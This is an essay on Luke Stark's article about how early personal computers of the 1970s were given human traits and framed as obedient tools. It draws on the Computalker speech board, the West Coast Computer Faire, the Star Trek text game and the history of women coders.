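# Luke Stark's "Here Come the 'Computer People'": Human-like Machines and Command in Early Personal Computing

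## The article and the world of the first personal computers

"Here Come the 'Computer People': Anthropomorphosis, Command, and Control in Early Personal Computing" is an article by the media scholar Luke Stark, published in the October–December 2020 issue of *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* (pages 53 to 70). It is about the first years of the personal computer. Its title combines the idea that the machine was becoming something like a person with the idea that it was there to take orders, and the two do not obviously belong together. The following discussion is based on the article's title, its 97 references and Stark's other work, not its full text, so any account of Stark's argument drawn from the references is an inference.

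Stark teaches at Western University in London, Ontario, and studies how computing deals with human feeling. In his doctoral project at New York University, he traced the ancestry of mood-tracking apps and asked how psychological techniques became part of phone design, according to NYU Humanities' profile *Luke Stark*. Western University's profile *Charles Luke Stark* lists a longer history that grew out of this interest, *Reordering Emotion*, as under contract with the MIT Press. Stark describes the book as running from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) in the 1940s to present-day social media and AI. The hobby computers of the 1970s fall about halfway through that period. Stark's 2024 paper on AI as a form of animation discusses chatbots.

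### The words in the title

"Computer people" already meant computer specialists in the 1970s. Ted Nelson used the phrase that way in *Computer Lib*, a manifesto he self-published in 1974, partly to find out how angry it would make them. Stark's title may refer to these specialists or to computers that resemble people.

Anthropomorphism is the ascribing of human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. *Interactive Computing* (2025), an essay on the origins of the personal computer, gives an example. An employee of Scientific Data Systems, a computer maker of the 1960s, recalled that research scientists would forgive a "temperamental" computer the way one forgives a beautiful woman. The scientists presumably did not believe that the computer had moods. Charlton (2006), in *How Human Is Your Computer?*, thinks it unrealistic that adults ascribe feelings and purposes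 to their everyday computers as they do to animals. He finds it more realistic that some people see human-like characteristics in a computer without believing it is sentient. An advertisement can likewise give a computer a personality without convincing any reader that it has one. A historian of such advertisements is therefore studying a way of talking about and picturing computers, which may have effects of its own.

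Stark's title uses the rarer word *anthropomorphosis*, which literally means a change into human form. In Ovid's story of Pygmalion, for example, an ivory statue becomes a living woman. A visitor who merely imagined that the statue looked sad would be anthropomorphising it. The choice of word suggests, but does not prove, that Stark is more interested in how designers, copywriters and illustrators gave the computer human features than in a mistake by users.

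"Command and control" began as a military term for directing forces through orders and reports. The American air-defence system SAGE, begun in the 1950s, was a computerised example. Radar returns appeared as blips on a screen, and an operator could select one with a light gun to learn more about it, then send defences against it. In computing, a command is also simply an instruction typed at a keyboard. Stark's title has a comma between "Command" and "Control", so "Command" can refer to the typed kind as well as the military one.

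Emotional labour also belongs with these terms, although it is not in the title. It is the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's name for managing one's feelings, and how one shows them, as part of a paid job. Her best-known example is the flight attendant who has to stay warm towards a rude passenger because warmth is part of the service the airline sells. Stark wrote about emotional labour in the on-demand economy for the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, four years before the article on personal computers. The idea becomes relevant to machines when a computer takes on work, such as a receptionist's or a tutor's, in which the employer was paying partly for pleasantness.

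### From the laboratory to the kit

Through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, someone who wanted to use a computer usually handed a stack of punched cards to an operator and came back later for the result. If the program had a mistake, they corrected the cards and queued again. According to *Interactive Computing*, the habit of sitting down at the machine and getting an answer at once came out of SAGE. In 1955 and 1956 two engineers on the project, Wesley Clark and Ken Olsen, built a small transistor computer called the TX-0 to prove that the technology worked. After that the machine had no further purpose. People at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began using it more or less as they liked, and many of them got hooked.

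Olsen later founded Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold laboratories and engineering firms computers they could use in this way. Its PDP-8 of 1965 was about the size of a street mailbox and cost $18,000. The company sold about 50,000 of them over fifteen years, advertising them as "approachable, variable, easy to talk to, personal machines". By the early 1970s, thousands of scientists and engineers had had a computer to themselves for an evening, but very few could have one at home.

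That changed in January 1975, when a small Albuquerque company called MITS announced a computer named the Altair in that month's *Popular Electronics*, as Turkle recounts in *Computers and People*. It cost about $400 as a kit, which the buyer soldered together. The basic machine had no keyboard or screen. Its owner entered a program by flipping switches on the front panel, one binary number at a time, and read the result from a row of lights. More capable systems cost more. A 1977 *New Yorker* piece by Tony Hiss, which Stark lists among his references and Afflictor's *I’m Also Sitting On One Of The Big Stories* excerpts, described a kit for less than $2,000 that did what a full-sized computer did and took up about as much room as an Olivetti typewriter.

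*The Hobby Computer Culture* (2025) argues that from 1975 to early 1977, personal computers belonged almost entirely to hobbyists who found them fascinating in themselves. The machines had no clear practical use, and their owners did not much mind. The cover of the first issue of the magazine *BYTE*, in 1975, called computers "the world's greatest toy". In the spring of 1976, Bill Gates argued for good software because it would keep a computer interesting for years, so that it did not end up gathering dust in a closet after a few months.

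Hobbyists met in clubs, and the Homebrew Computer Club, south of San Francisco, became the most famous. Grosch (1976), a columnist who had heard about the club but not yet attended, reported that it met for hours every two weeks at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and drew more people than the local chapter of the main professional society for computing. He understood that most of them were technically accomplished, including physicists, computer science students, and employees of computer and chip companies. They came to boast of their adventures, compare notes, and warn one another about dishonest suppliers. They were also supposed to exchange software, but Grosch was skeptical that they did.

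A reader survey from another part of the hobby fits his account. The People's Computer Company was a non-profit publisher in Menlo Park, California, whose founder, Bob Albrecht, let anyone off the street come in and use a computer. Its newsletter, PCC, surveyed its readers around the start of 1977. Of the 191 people who had replied, 124 worked with computers for a living. Thirty of these used large machines, 24 used minicomputers such as the PDP-8, and only 22 used microcomputers alone; the rest used several types or did not specify. Judging by their names, almost 97 per cent of the readers were men. This puzzled the editors, who remarked that most computer-related fields were less lopsided. *Interactive Computing* supports their remark, estimating that women held a third or more of programming jobs around 1960. Respondents may not have been typical readers, but even a publication devoted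 to computing for everybody seems to have been read largely by people who already worked with computers.

### Looking for the consumer

Some in the trade were already thinking about a much larger public. In *Personal Computing*, Portia Isaacson announced a new era in which processing power would be abundantly available to "the individual consumer". She was a computer science professor at the University of Texas at Dallas and also a principal in a computer shop that her husband ran, so she was describing customers she hoped to have as well as a trend she had observed.

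The machines that might suit such customers arrived in 1977, among them the Apple II and the Commodore PET, which a buyer could take out of the box and plug in, but the customers took longer to appear. *From Programming to Products* (Nooney et al., 2020) describes a shift from computer hobbyists to computer users that was still under way in the early 1980s. Apart from a few niche systems, microcomputers then required users to learn to type commands to the operating system. The paper quotes a reader of the magazine *Softalk* who wrote in 1981 that most people who wanted the pleasure and profit of a computer were "still out yonder", afraid of programming languages. In the years that concern Stark, then, sellers largely had to imagine home users and then persuade them. That gave sellers a reason to present the computer as friendly and easily mastered, though it does not show how often they did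 so.

### The first West Coast Computer Faire

Hobbyists and would-be consumers met at the West Coast Computer Faire, first held in San Francisco on 16 and 17 April 1977. Jim Warren and Bob Reiling organised it. Tebbutt (1980), in *The 5th West Coast Computer Faire*, describes Warren as a former roller-skating instructor who had edited *Dr Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine. Grasso (2019) notes in *Exhibit / May 7, 2019* that the spelling "Faire" recalls the Renaissance Faire, another Californian gathering of enthusiasts. According to the Computer History Museum's *People and computers*, the show drew about 180 exhibitors and more than 12,000 people, and was the biggest computer show in the world at the time. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak showed the Apple II there, and Chuck Peddle showed the PET.

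The West Coast Computer Faire, where the consumer computer debuted, also included a conference, with one session titled "People and Computers". Publicity promised banquets at the St. Francis Hotel with an odd assortment of speakers. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl was to talk about robots one could make for fun and profit. Henry Tropp, a historian working with the Smithsonian Institution, would present the 1940s as the first era of personal computing, and the film-maker John Whitney would speak on the computer in visual art.

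Printed matter from the fair is a main source for Stark's article. There was a good deal of it, including a thick volume of conference proceedings and a free newspaper, the *Silicon Gulch Gazette*, and some of it travelled well beyond San Francisco. People's Computer Company's magazine *People's Computers* (1977), which had distributors in Switzerland, West Germany and Japan, reprinted a beginner's introduction from the proceedings in its May–June 1977 issue. This material is useful evidence because it preserves the jokes and comparisons people used before anyone had settled what a personal computer was. But enthusiasts and sellers wrote nearly all of it, so it shows how they wanted newcomers to think of the machine and cannot establish what newcomers thought.

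### The histories Stark draws on

The other large group of works in Stark's list is histories of computing, which disagree about who deserves the credit. Steven Levy's *Hackers* and Paul Freiberger and Michael Swaine's *Fire in the Valley*, both from 1984, are the early classics. Levy follows a creed of open access and distrust of authority from the MIT laboratories to the California clubs. Freiberger and Swaine, journalists who covered the industry, tell the story of the clubs, the start-ups and the fair itself. Both books attribute the personal computer largely to the idealism of people such as Albrecht and Lee Felsenstein, an engineer with roots in Berkeley radical politics who designed hardware and helped set up public computer terminals around the Bay Area.

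*Interactive Computing* objects that this idealism was neither necessary nor sufficient. The Altair owed its existence mainly to Ed Roberts, an Air Force veteran in Albuquerque, and Les Solomon, a magazine editor in New York, neither of them a hippie. The idealism of a few Californians also does not explain why orders came in from all over the country. The objection is sound about the Altair's origin, and the PCC survey supports it on the demand side, since the thousands of buyers were probably mostly technical people who already liked computers. It is weaker against the older books as guides to how people talked about the machines, because counterculture figures wrote and published much of what hobbyists read.

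Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) follows Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and his circle, and shows that the counterculture and the military research world had more in common than either liked to admit. Part of the counterculture took from cybernetics the idea that people, machines and nature were all systems exchanging information. Brand's circle then helped to recast the computer, which had recently been a symbol of bureaucracy and war, as a tool for personal freedom. Turner's account is an important precedent for Stark's study of command and control because it means that talk of liberation in the 1970s did not necessarily displace the older military ideas and may have preserved some of them.

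Joy Lisi Rankin's *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018) departs furthest from the story of heroic inventors. Rankin starts a decade before the Altair, with time-sharing, in which one large computer switches between many terminals so quickly that each user seems to have it to themselves. At Dartmouth College, John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz built such a system in 1964, together with BASIC, a programming language for beginners, and extended it to schools and other colleges in New England. Pupils in Minnesota played and wrote games on a state-supported network, and users of the PLATO system at the University of Illinois sent messages and chatted online. Rankin's main characters are these students and teachers, whom she calls computing citizens. On her account, they made computing personal and sociable before anyone could buy a computer of their own, using shared machines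 that universities and public money largely paid for. She also describes how computing at Dartmouth, then a men's college, took on a masculine character.

Her book changes the significance of the events of 1975 to 1977. If ordinary people were already using computers in the 1960s, the kit makers and the exhibitors in San Francisco offered the public a new way to use computers rather than its first access to them. One person could now buy a computer, take it home and give it orders without sharing it with anyone. Many of these owners typed their instructions in the version of BASIC that Gates and Paul Allen wrote for the Altair, which was itself descended from the one Kemeny and Kurtz had made for Dartmouth's students.

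## How early computers were given human traits

A hobby computer of 1977 had a few thousand bytes of memory and typically showed its output in capital letters on a teleprinter or television screen. Yet the material from the West Coast Computer Faire that Stark cites includes an item called "Brain Food" and advertisements for two speech synthesisers, which produce an artificial voice. Judging by that selection, the first half of his argument concerns how people presented machines of very limited ability as having brains, voices or personalities. Speech is a good test case because hobbyists could buy synthesisers to give their computers this human trait.

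### The Computalker

D. Lloyd Rice and Jim Cooper worked in the phonetics laboratory of the University of California, Los Angeles, and built computers at home. According to S100 Computers' *Computalker*, a page on a site for enthusiasts of the period's hardware, they realized they could make a speech board for the IMSAI, a computer modelled on the Altair. They advertised the Computalker CT-1 in the magazine *Byte* in November 1976, shipped the first one early in 1977, and sold about 1,000 over the next four years. According to *World's first speech synthesizer for a personal computer (#1)*, the first such product was the Model 1000, which Wirt Atmar designed for a company called Ai Cybernetic Systems and which preceded the Computalker by at least three months.

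The CT-1 imitated the way a body makes speech instead of playing back recordings. Speech starts as the buzz of the vocal folds or the hiss of air forced through a narrow gap, as in "s". The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Phoneticians call the strengthened bands formants, and listeners tell vowels apart largely by the lowest two. In a typical man's speech these lie at about 270 and 2,300 cycles per second in "heed", and at about 730 and 1,100 in "hod". A circuit that can buzz, hiss and shift a few resonances can therefore produce sounds that people hear as speech.

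The board had nine such controls, according to an enthusiast's account in Matrixsynth's *Computalker Speech Synthesizer* (2026). They governed pitch, the formant frequencies, hissing consonants, the breathy sound of "h" and other features. The owner's computer sent a stream of values for these controls, which the board turned into a sound wave. The stream ran at 500 to 900 bytes a second, according to S100 Computers. Telephone-quality digital audio takes 8,000, so the method needed between a ninth and a sixteenth of the data. Four kilobytes of memory would still have held only five to eight seconds of speech.

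Working out the values by hand would have been very tedious, so the makers supplied a program, CSR1, to calculate them. The owner entered a sentence as phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words, and the program turned them into speech. In principle, the CT-1 could pronounce any English word. In June 1979, The Economist's *Computers learn to talk* still described a talking machine with an unlimited vocabulary as something that might be a few months away. Either the reporter had not heard of the hobbyists' boards or did not consider their output speech.

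Opinions of the voice differ. S100 Computers calls it highly intelligible and quite natural. Guzis (2020), in *found it*, recalled sending away for the demonstration cassette and finding it hilarious, particularly the singing. They could both be right, since a voice can be easy to understand and still sound funny. But neither account is a listening test, and a demonstration tape contains only what its makers chose to include. It is harder to know how clearly the board pronounced sentences that buyers typed in at home. The board had no access to the meaning of those sentences and would have used the same method to pronounce any text.

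### How its makers sold it

*Computalker Model CT-1 Speech Synthesizer* (Rice and Cooper, 1976), the Computalker's sales sheet, was fairly sober, with photographs, a chart, a price list and some explanatory text. Rice was more playful in his article for the August issue of *Byte* (1976), titled "Friends, Humans, and Countryrobots: Lend Me Your Ears", after Mark Antony's funeral speech in *Julius Caesar*. The title casts the computer as an orator addressing fellow citizens, some of them robots. The magazine recommended the article to readers who had reached a certain point in their experiments with "audio output", and hobbyists evidently enjoyed the joke as well as buying the synthesizer.

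The same issue carried *The Time Has Come to Talk* by Atmar (1976), the designer of the rival Model 1000. Atmar began with the Walrus from *Through the Looking-Glass*, then asked whether a dream, especially one from science fiction, helps to make itself come true. His example was the Moon landing, which Kepler and Cyrano de Bergerac had imagined three centuries earlier. This opening presents a circuit board as the fulfilment of an old story. It also suggests that readers already knew the human-like computer from fiction, so sellers did not have to invent it.

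At the first fair, Rice gave a talk called "The computer should speak YOUR language". Computer History Museum's *Speech recognition and speech synthesis by computer* (1977) lists the talk alongside a paper on speech recognition and another on programming methods for synthesis. Rice's title implies that a computer should have the human ability to speak so that its owner does not have to learn its codes. But buyers of the CT-1 still had to spell out their sentences in phonemes.

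Some good reasons for giving a computer a voice had little to do with making it seem human. Schmandt, writing in the 1980s in *Voice Communication with Computers*, pointed out that speech is useful to people whose hands and eyes are busy, and that it lets them consult a distant database by telephone. The flyer for the first West Coast Computer Faire announced sessions on speech synthesis and on personal computers for the physically handicapped. A blind programmer might well have bought a talking computer without caring whether it had a personality. Schmandt also wrote that a voice may be less intimidating to newcomers, a motive closer to what would interest Stark.

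Some of the demand for talking computers came from hobbyists themselves. In April 1976 McDaniel, an employee of the established synthesiser maker Votrax, wrote to confirm a conversation about a kit. In *Votrax makes the speech synthesis kit for under $ 1K*, McDaniel (1976) admitted that the company had not known about the hobbyist market. He offered a kit for no more than $1,000, about two and a half times the price of the basic Altair, if he could learn how many people might want one. In this case, at least, hobbyists seem to have been interested in a talking computer before anyone tried to advertise one to them.

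### Brains, bores and a Model T

The other speech product in Stark's list is the Logistics Synthesizer, probably the 1977 music and speech device that Bradley (2018) and other enthusiasts discussed on a mailing list. It consisted of two boards that needed a separate computer and a program to run them. So much of the advertisement dealt with electrical power that one contributor guessed the design engineer had written it. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the company ever sold any. The product offered a human ability, but its advertisement apparently gave a good deal of space to voltage regulation, so it is a weak example of a seller giving a machine a personality.

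Processor Technology named its Sol-20, a complete computer with a built-in keyboard, after Les Solomon, the magazine editor who had helped to launch the Altair. Naming a computer after a colleague is a very mild way of humanising it, and most buyers may not have known where the name came from. It is unclear whether Stark had the name in mind. Creative Computing (1980), a hobby magazine's anthology, included the company in its report on the first fair, alongside Computalker and Heuristics, whose Speechlab board recognised spoken words.

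The title "Brain Food" is ambiguous. It could mean that the computer is a brain that needs feeding with programs or data, which would fit Stark's subject, but people also use the phrase for reading that stimulates their own minds. The brochure from the Lawrence Hall of Science, the University of California's public science centre in Berkeley, probably served a different purpose from the advertisements. Children and other visitors could use computer terminals there, so the centre had to explain the machine to people who had no thought of buying one. Stark also cites an advertisement by Micro-AP, a software company, from the fifth fair, held on 14–16 March 1980 according to the West Coast Computer Faire (1980) programme. Micro-AP was known for a program that stored and retrieved records. This work resembles an office clerk's, though the advertisement may not have made that comparison.

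Sources chosen because they portray computers as human-like cannot show how common such portrayals were. In an advertisement in the October 1976 issue of Byte (1976), Southwest Technical Products called its own computer "a big bore". Its owners had nothing to talk about at club meetings, presumably because the machine gave them no trouble. "Bore" can describe a person or an object, but in the advertisement it is the owners who have the social difficulties. An advertisement in the May 1977 issue of Kilobaud (1977) compared a computer with a Model T Ford and a DC-3 airliner, two machines famous for being dependable and widely used. Most of the article titles in that issue were about technical subjects such as data converters and interrupts, and the humorous ones tended to tease the hobbyist, as in "Who's Afraid of RS-232?", about a standard for connecting equipment. Giving computers human traits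 was one of several ways to write about them. To say more than that, a historian would have to count all the advertisements in a run of magazines.

### Brains before microcomputers

People had been comparing computers to brains for about thirty years when the first fair opened. Joseph Wilson, in *The Ghost in the Machine*, traces the comparison to research after the Second World War, when scientists needed ways to talk about the immaterial workings of computers. Stark cites three writers who help explain its effects.

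In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical switches that either fire or do not, and showed that networks of them could carry out logical operations. In *The Mechanization of the Mind*, a history of cybernetics, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that the cyberneticians who built on this work were mainly turning the human mind into a machine rather than humanising machines. If he is right, "brain" was a less extravagant word for a computer than it now appears, because scientists had already described the brain in terms that could also fit a computer. A hobbyist in 1977 could have picked up the idea without reading any cybernetics, since newspapers had been writing about electronic brains since the 1940s.

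In *Affect and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Elizabeth Wilson finds curiosity, surprise and shame throughout early AI research, both in the researchers' relations with their machines and in their relations with one another. This contradicts the common story that they cared only about reasoning and that emotion entered the field much later. Alan Turing, for example, wrote in 1950 that machines frequently took him by surprise. The strong feelings of hobbyists look less eccentric by comparison. A writer reviewing speech equipment in *Creative Computing* in 1983 remembered having been a "proud papa" one night, apparently because of a computer. Wilson's approach makes such pride worth studying in its own right, even if the machine has no feelings.

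In *Computer as Rorschach* (1980), the sociologist Sherry Turkle compares the computer to a Rorschach test, in which a psychologist treats what a person sees in an inkblot as evidence about that person. She argues that people's ideas about computers likewise express political and private concerns, some of which they are not fully aware of. She found this among the general public and, in a more developed form, among experts, who could use programming to work through personal issues about control and mastery. She grants that other technologies also arouse strong feelings.

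Turkle's account complicates any argument that relies on advertisements. If the computer is an inkblot, its users supply much of what they see in it, and two readers of the same advertisement may see the computer differently. Her account also suggests a possible link between the two themes in Stark's title, human-like machines and command. A programmer who enjoys mastery may want the machine to be enough like a person for its obedience to be satisfying. This is an inference from Turkle's account, and her own argument does not depend on it.

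### Personifying computers without encouragement

Perhaps people treat anything that responds to them as a person. This simpler explanation could make the advertisements almost irrelevant.

Karl Scheibe and Margaret Erwin published evidence for this in 1979, in "The Computer as Alter" (*alter* is Latin for "other", here meaning the other party in an encounter). They had 40 undergraduates play computer games and examined how the players spoke about the machine. Thirty-nine personified it, and the players used personal pronouns most often in the games where the computer seemed more "intelligent". Advertising cannot easily explain that difference between games. The students had seen any advertisements before they played, so the difference must have come from the games. However, a game casts the computer as an opponent, which is already a role for a person. Charlton's point about everyday computers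 also implies that the players need not have thought the machine was sentient.

"Computers Are Social Actors" (1994), by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber, examined how people behave toward computers, not only what they say about them. The researchers took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held. They reported five experiments with experienced computer users. In the one on politeness, a computer tutored participants, who then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked for them than when they answered elsewhere, much as people are kinder about a lesson when speaking to the teacher who gave it. In another experiment, participants thought better of a computer tutor's performance when a different computer praised it than when it praised itself.

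Two of the remaining experiments used recorded voices. Participants treated different voices as different social actors, even when both came from one machine, and they applied gender stereotypes to male and female voices. The last experiment addressed the objection that people were responding to the programmer rather than the computer. Participants thinking of a programmer responded differently from those thinking of the computer, which counts against that objection. The participants did not believe that the computers were human, so such a mistake cannot explain their behaviour.

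Together, the two studies make it very unlikely that advertisers created the habit of personifying computers, but the habit may still depend on cues. Nass and his colleagues gave their computers words, the role of tutor and, in some cases, a voice, all of which are design choices. All the participants had also grown up in a country where people had called computers brains for decades. A cleaner test would need users who had never heard computers described this way, and by 1979 they would have been hard to find among American undergraduates.

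Advertising could still matter a good deal to people who had no computer. Most of the public only read about talking computers, or heard one briefly at a stand. *‘Today, Computers Should Interest Everybody’*, a study of what microcomputers meant to the public around 1980, explains why promoters had to present them carefully. Promoters who stressed how radically computers would change life risked reminding people of a dehumanised future, so they also had to make the machine reassuring and familiar. A friendly voice was one way to do this. Another, which required no human traits, was to put the computer in familiar surroundings under its owner's control.

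Design and advertising could also determine whether a computer resembled a genius, a child or a servant, which the tendency to personify does not settle by itself. Rice's robots of 1976 were fellow citizens with a speech to make. At the fourth fair, in 1979, Lee Felsenstein gave a paper on "The golemic approach" in a session called "Computers for people", according to Computer History Museum's *Computers for people* (1979). In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that someone brings to life, often to do their work. Teja's 1981 handbook *Teaching Your Computer to Talk*, which has a chapter on adding "ears" to a microcomputer, is subtitled "a manual of command and response". When the makers of the Computalker released a new speech board, the 1983 review in *Creative Computing* said that it let a computer talk, bellow or whisper "in its master's voice".

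## How the user was put in command

Computing took its language of command partly from the armed forces. Paul Edwards traces this influence in *The Closed World* (1996), a history of computing in Cold War America. He argues that the military paid for much of the early research and shaped people's ideas of what computers were for. His title refers to a vision in which sensors send a central computer all the important information, so that commanders can manage events from a screen.

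SAGE, an air-defence system designed to track bombers, was the model. By the time it was fully working, in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union was turning to missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Edwards concludes that SAGE did more for the idea of control than for the defence of the United States. His other main example comes from the Vietnam War. The US Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, and operators in Thailand watched the signals on computer screens and used them to direct bombers. The operators could give orders quickly, but they knew only what the system reported, and the North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors, for instance by playing recordings of trucks.

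The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider brought military and civilian ideas of command together in his work. *Self-Motivating Exhilaration* recounts that the director of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, picked him in 1962 to oversee its computing research. Licklider renamed the programme, which had been called Command and Control Research, and spent much of its money on interactive computing. In an earlier passage quoted in *Interactive Computing*, he had proposed that people set the goals and ask the questions, "at least in the early years", while the computer did the clerical work between decisions. He called this "man-computer symbiosis", though it also sounds much like the relationship between a manager and a clerk.

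By 1977 James White could promise a similar arrangement to anyone who bought a home computer. His introduction for beginners in *People's Computers* assured readers that computers "do nothing unless instructed to do so". He compared the work an owner could order to the building of the Great Pyramid, which he reckoned had taken 100,000 men 20 years. In two years, he wrote, a home computer could do the calculations of a million men working day and night with pencil and paper. At his figure of 500,000 operations a second, each man would have to finish one operation every two seconds, which is plausible only for very small sums. White pictured the owner as the master of an enormous workforce, but he also insisted that the computer was a tool and could no more act by itself than any other machine.

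### In the captain's chair

Many early users practised giving orders by playing *Star Trek*, a text game based on the television series. Mike Mayfield, a Californian high school student, wrote the first version in 1971. Bob Leedom expanded it in 1974 as *Super Star Trek*, which later appeared in David Ahl's book *BASIC Computer Games*. Computer owners could copy the program from the book into their machines line by line.

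The player commands the starship *Enterprise*. At the start, the program prints the player's orders, which might be to destroy 17 Klingon warships within 30 days. The galaxy is a grid of 64 quadrants, each divided into 64 sectors. Typing SRS produces a short-range scan, a map of the current quadrant drawn in keyboard characters. LRS produces a long-range scan, which shows each nearby quadrant as a three-digit number. For example, 207 means two Klingons, no starbases and seven stars. NAV moves the ship, SHE sets its shields, and PHA and TOR fire its phasers and torpedoes. After each command, the program calculates the result, prints a report and waits for the next command.

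The arithmetic of the game is simple, but the best command depends on the situation. The ship starts with 3,000 units of energy for almost everything, and crossing four quadrants uses 42. Energy in the shields is unavailable for the phasers. Phasers weaken with distance, so a player who stays far from the enemy has to use more energy to do the same damage. Torpedoes use very little energy, but the ship carries only ten and the player has to work out the angle. Docking at a starbase replenishes energy and torpedoes, though each long trip uses a day.

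In Leedom's version, many of the reports come from the ship's officers. If the player types an impossible course, Lieutenant Sulu reports, "Incorrect course data, sir!" When the player changes the shields, the control room confirms their new level "per your command". Another program might have answered the same typing mistake with a question mark or an error code, but here a subordinate reports it respectfully. The officers exist only in these lines of text, which make the computer seem both more like a person and more obedient. The lines directly connect the two themes of Stark's title, human-like machines and command, whether or not Stark discusses them.

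The captain's chair is a revealing model of computer use because the captain does none of the ship's work. A captain asks for information, makes a decision and relies on others to carry it out, much as the owner of a microcomputer typed a command and waited. But the captain also has superiors. If the player tries to leave the galaxy, Lieutenant Uhura, a Black woman in the series, passes on a message from Starfleet refusing permission. The owner could escape even this authority by editing the program, which gave them a kind of command that the fictional captain did not have. Changing one number would give the ship ten times the energy.

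In the television series, the ship's computer had much less personality than the game's error messages. According to *Star Trek (1966-69)*, the computer never even had a name. In the episode "The Ultimate Computer", a new machine takes over the ship and threatens to make its crew unnecessary. On a vintage-computer mailing list, Ian (2016) described the *Enterprise*'s computers as "command-and-control grammars", though with rather free wording. Another contributor recalled how often the series turned up in computing magazines of the mid-1970s. The theme lasted into the next decade. West Coast Computer Faire's *The Best of the Computer Faires, Volume V* (1980) lists a paper by David and Annie Fox on "The Starship Simulation Project" in its section on games and education.

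### Ted Nelson's promise

Ted Nelson also wanted people to control computers, but he had no interest in making the user a captain. He bound two books, *Computer Lib* and *Dream Machines*, back to back so that a reader could start from either cover. The first explains computers to the public, and the second describes what they could do for the imagination. His opponents were the "computer priesthood", the experts who kept their knowledge to themselves and so controlled the organisations that depended on it. In *Computer Lib* he asked for computers that were useful to individuals without "human servility being required". He thought people were already serving computers, or the people who ran them.

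Nelson was suspicious of human-like computers too. He wrote that man had created the myth of "the computer" in his own image, or in one of them: cold, sterile and oppressive. He thought the machine had no character and that people who ran bad systems used it as an excuse. He wanted the public to complain to those people, politely at first. In *Dream Machines*, he also argued that people could and must design the new media and that the details mattered deeply. On this view, a friendly personality could be as misleading as a forbidding one, because either would draw attention away from the computer's designers.

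At the first fair Nelson gave a banquet address, "Those Unforgettable Next Two Years". The organisers printed it in the proceedings, the Computer History Museum has a recording of the session, and Steven Levy quotes part of the speech in *Hackers*. Nelson predicted that small computers would change society as radically as the telephone or the car had, and that a fad was about to become a cult and then a consumer market. He was right about the direction but too optimistic about the timing, since many potential users were still afraid of programming in 1981. The speech is also somewhat at odds with his 1974 book, in which he wanted everybody to understand computers, because consumers can buy a product without understanding it.

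In his notes, Stark describes a conservatism in Nelson that Nelson's slogans might hide. Stark may have other passages in mind, but a footnote at the start of *Computer Lib / Dream Machines* supports the description. There, Nelson calls professionalism a spreading disease and gives subway conductors, social workers and bricklayers as examples of groups that can "bring things to a halt" unless they get what they demand. This sounds more like a complaint about strikes than a radical defense of workers. Yet on the same page he approves of challenges to doctors' authority and refers readers to two feminist books on women's health. Nelson distrusted any group that could make the public depend on it, and he seems to have distinguished little between powerful professions and trade unions.

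### Who were the "computer people"?

Nelson's "computer people" are the insiders, and the phrase was familiar before he used it. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) opens with a 1969 *Fortune* article about the gulf between managers and computer people. The computer people were young, moved easily between jobs and cared about their peers' opinions. Managers saw them as mere technicians or as threats to their own position, and either way resisted their presence "in the halls of power". The phrase therefore referred to programming staff who had an uncertain place in the chain of command and took orders from managers who often could not judge their work.

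Nelson usually calls himself a computer fan rather than one of the "computer people." A page or so later, though, he writes "we, the computer people" and tells everyone else that they are crazy to let "us" keep all the fun and power. He wants to abolish the boundary between the two groups, and he thinks readers can cross it by learning about computers.

This usage suggests that "Computer People" in Stark's title refers to specialists, or perhaps to the hobbyists who were joining them, although "anthropomorphosis" suggests the machines. The quotation marks would fit a deliberate pun. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and by the 1940s in the United States, usually a woman.

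### The people who had taken the orders

The planners of ENIAC, the American wartime computer, expected to keep the division of labour from hand calculation. Ensmenger describes how Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann separated planning from coding in the late 1940s. A planner, typically a male scientist or engineer, would analyse the problem and design the method. A coder, almost always a woman on the ENIAC project, would translate the plan into instructions for the machine. Officially, coders only carried out somebody else's thinking, as a stenographer would, but they did much more, because they had to understand both the mathematics and the hardware to find out why a program had failed.

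Later software took over part of the coder's job. According to Ensmenger, the designers of languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL hoped to eliminate the need for skilled programmers, but ended up raising programmers' status by relieving them of tedious work. Wendy Chun goes further in her 2004 essay "On Software", suggesting that programming as we know it began when the person in charge stopped commanding a "girl" and started commanding a machine. This is the clearest case of a computer taking a subordinate's place, although few hobbyists typing BASIC in 1977 probably knew about it.

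Mar Hicks tells a related story about Britain in *Programmed Inequality* (2017), showing that the same work could count as clerical or managerial depending on who did it. The civil service put the women who ran its calculating machines and early computers into separate grades with low pay and poor prospects. When it introduced equal pay in the 1950s, it excluded these grades, arguing that they contained no men to compare the women with. In the 1960s officials began to see computers as management tools and recruited men to run them. Women sometimes trained these men first.

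The American pattern differed. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, Misa (2021) used records of about 50,000 people from computer user groups and a professional society, covering 1950 to 1980. He dates the start of the gender bias that persists today to the mid-1980s, not earlier. His data show who was present but not their status, so women could have been numerous and still have held subordinate jobs. Even so, the data are evidence against treating Hicks's account of the British civil service as the history of computing everywhere.

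Arlie Hochschild's work explains what an employer might want from such workers besides accurate typing. In *The Managed Heart* (1983) she distinguishes surface acting, which is putting on the required expression, from deep acting, which is trying to feel the required emotion. The emotion need not be pleasant. The bill collectors she studied, for example, had to be intimidating. A computer has no feelings to manage, so by her definition it does no emotional labour. It can still produce the polite words that an employer had been paying someone to say, such as Lieutenant Sulu's "sir", which takes nobody any effort after Leedom has typed it.

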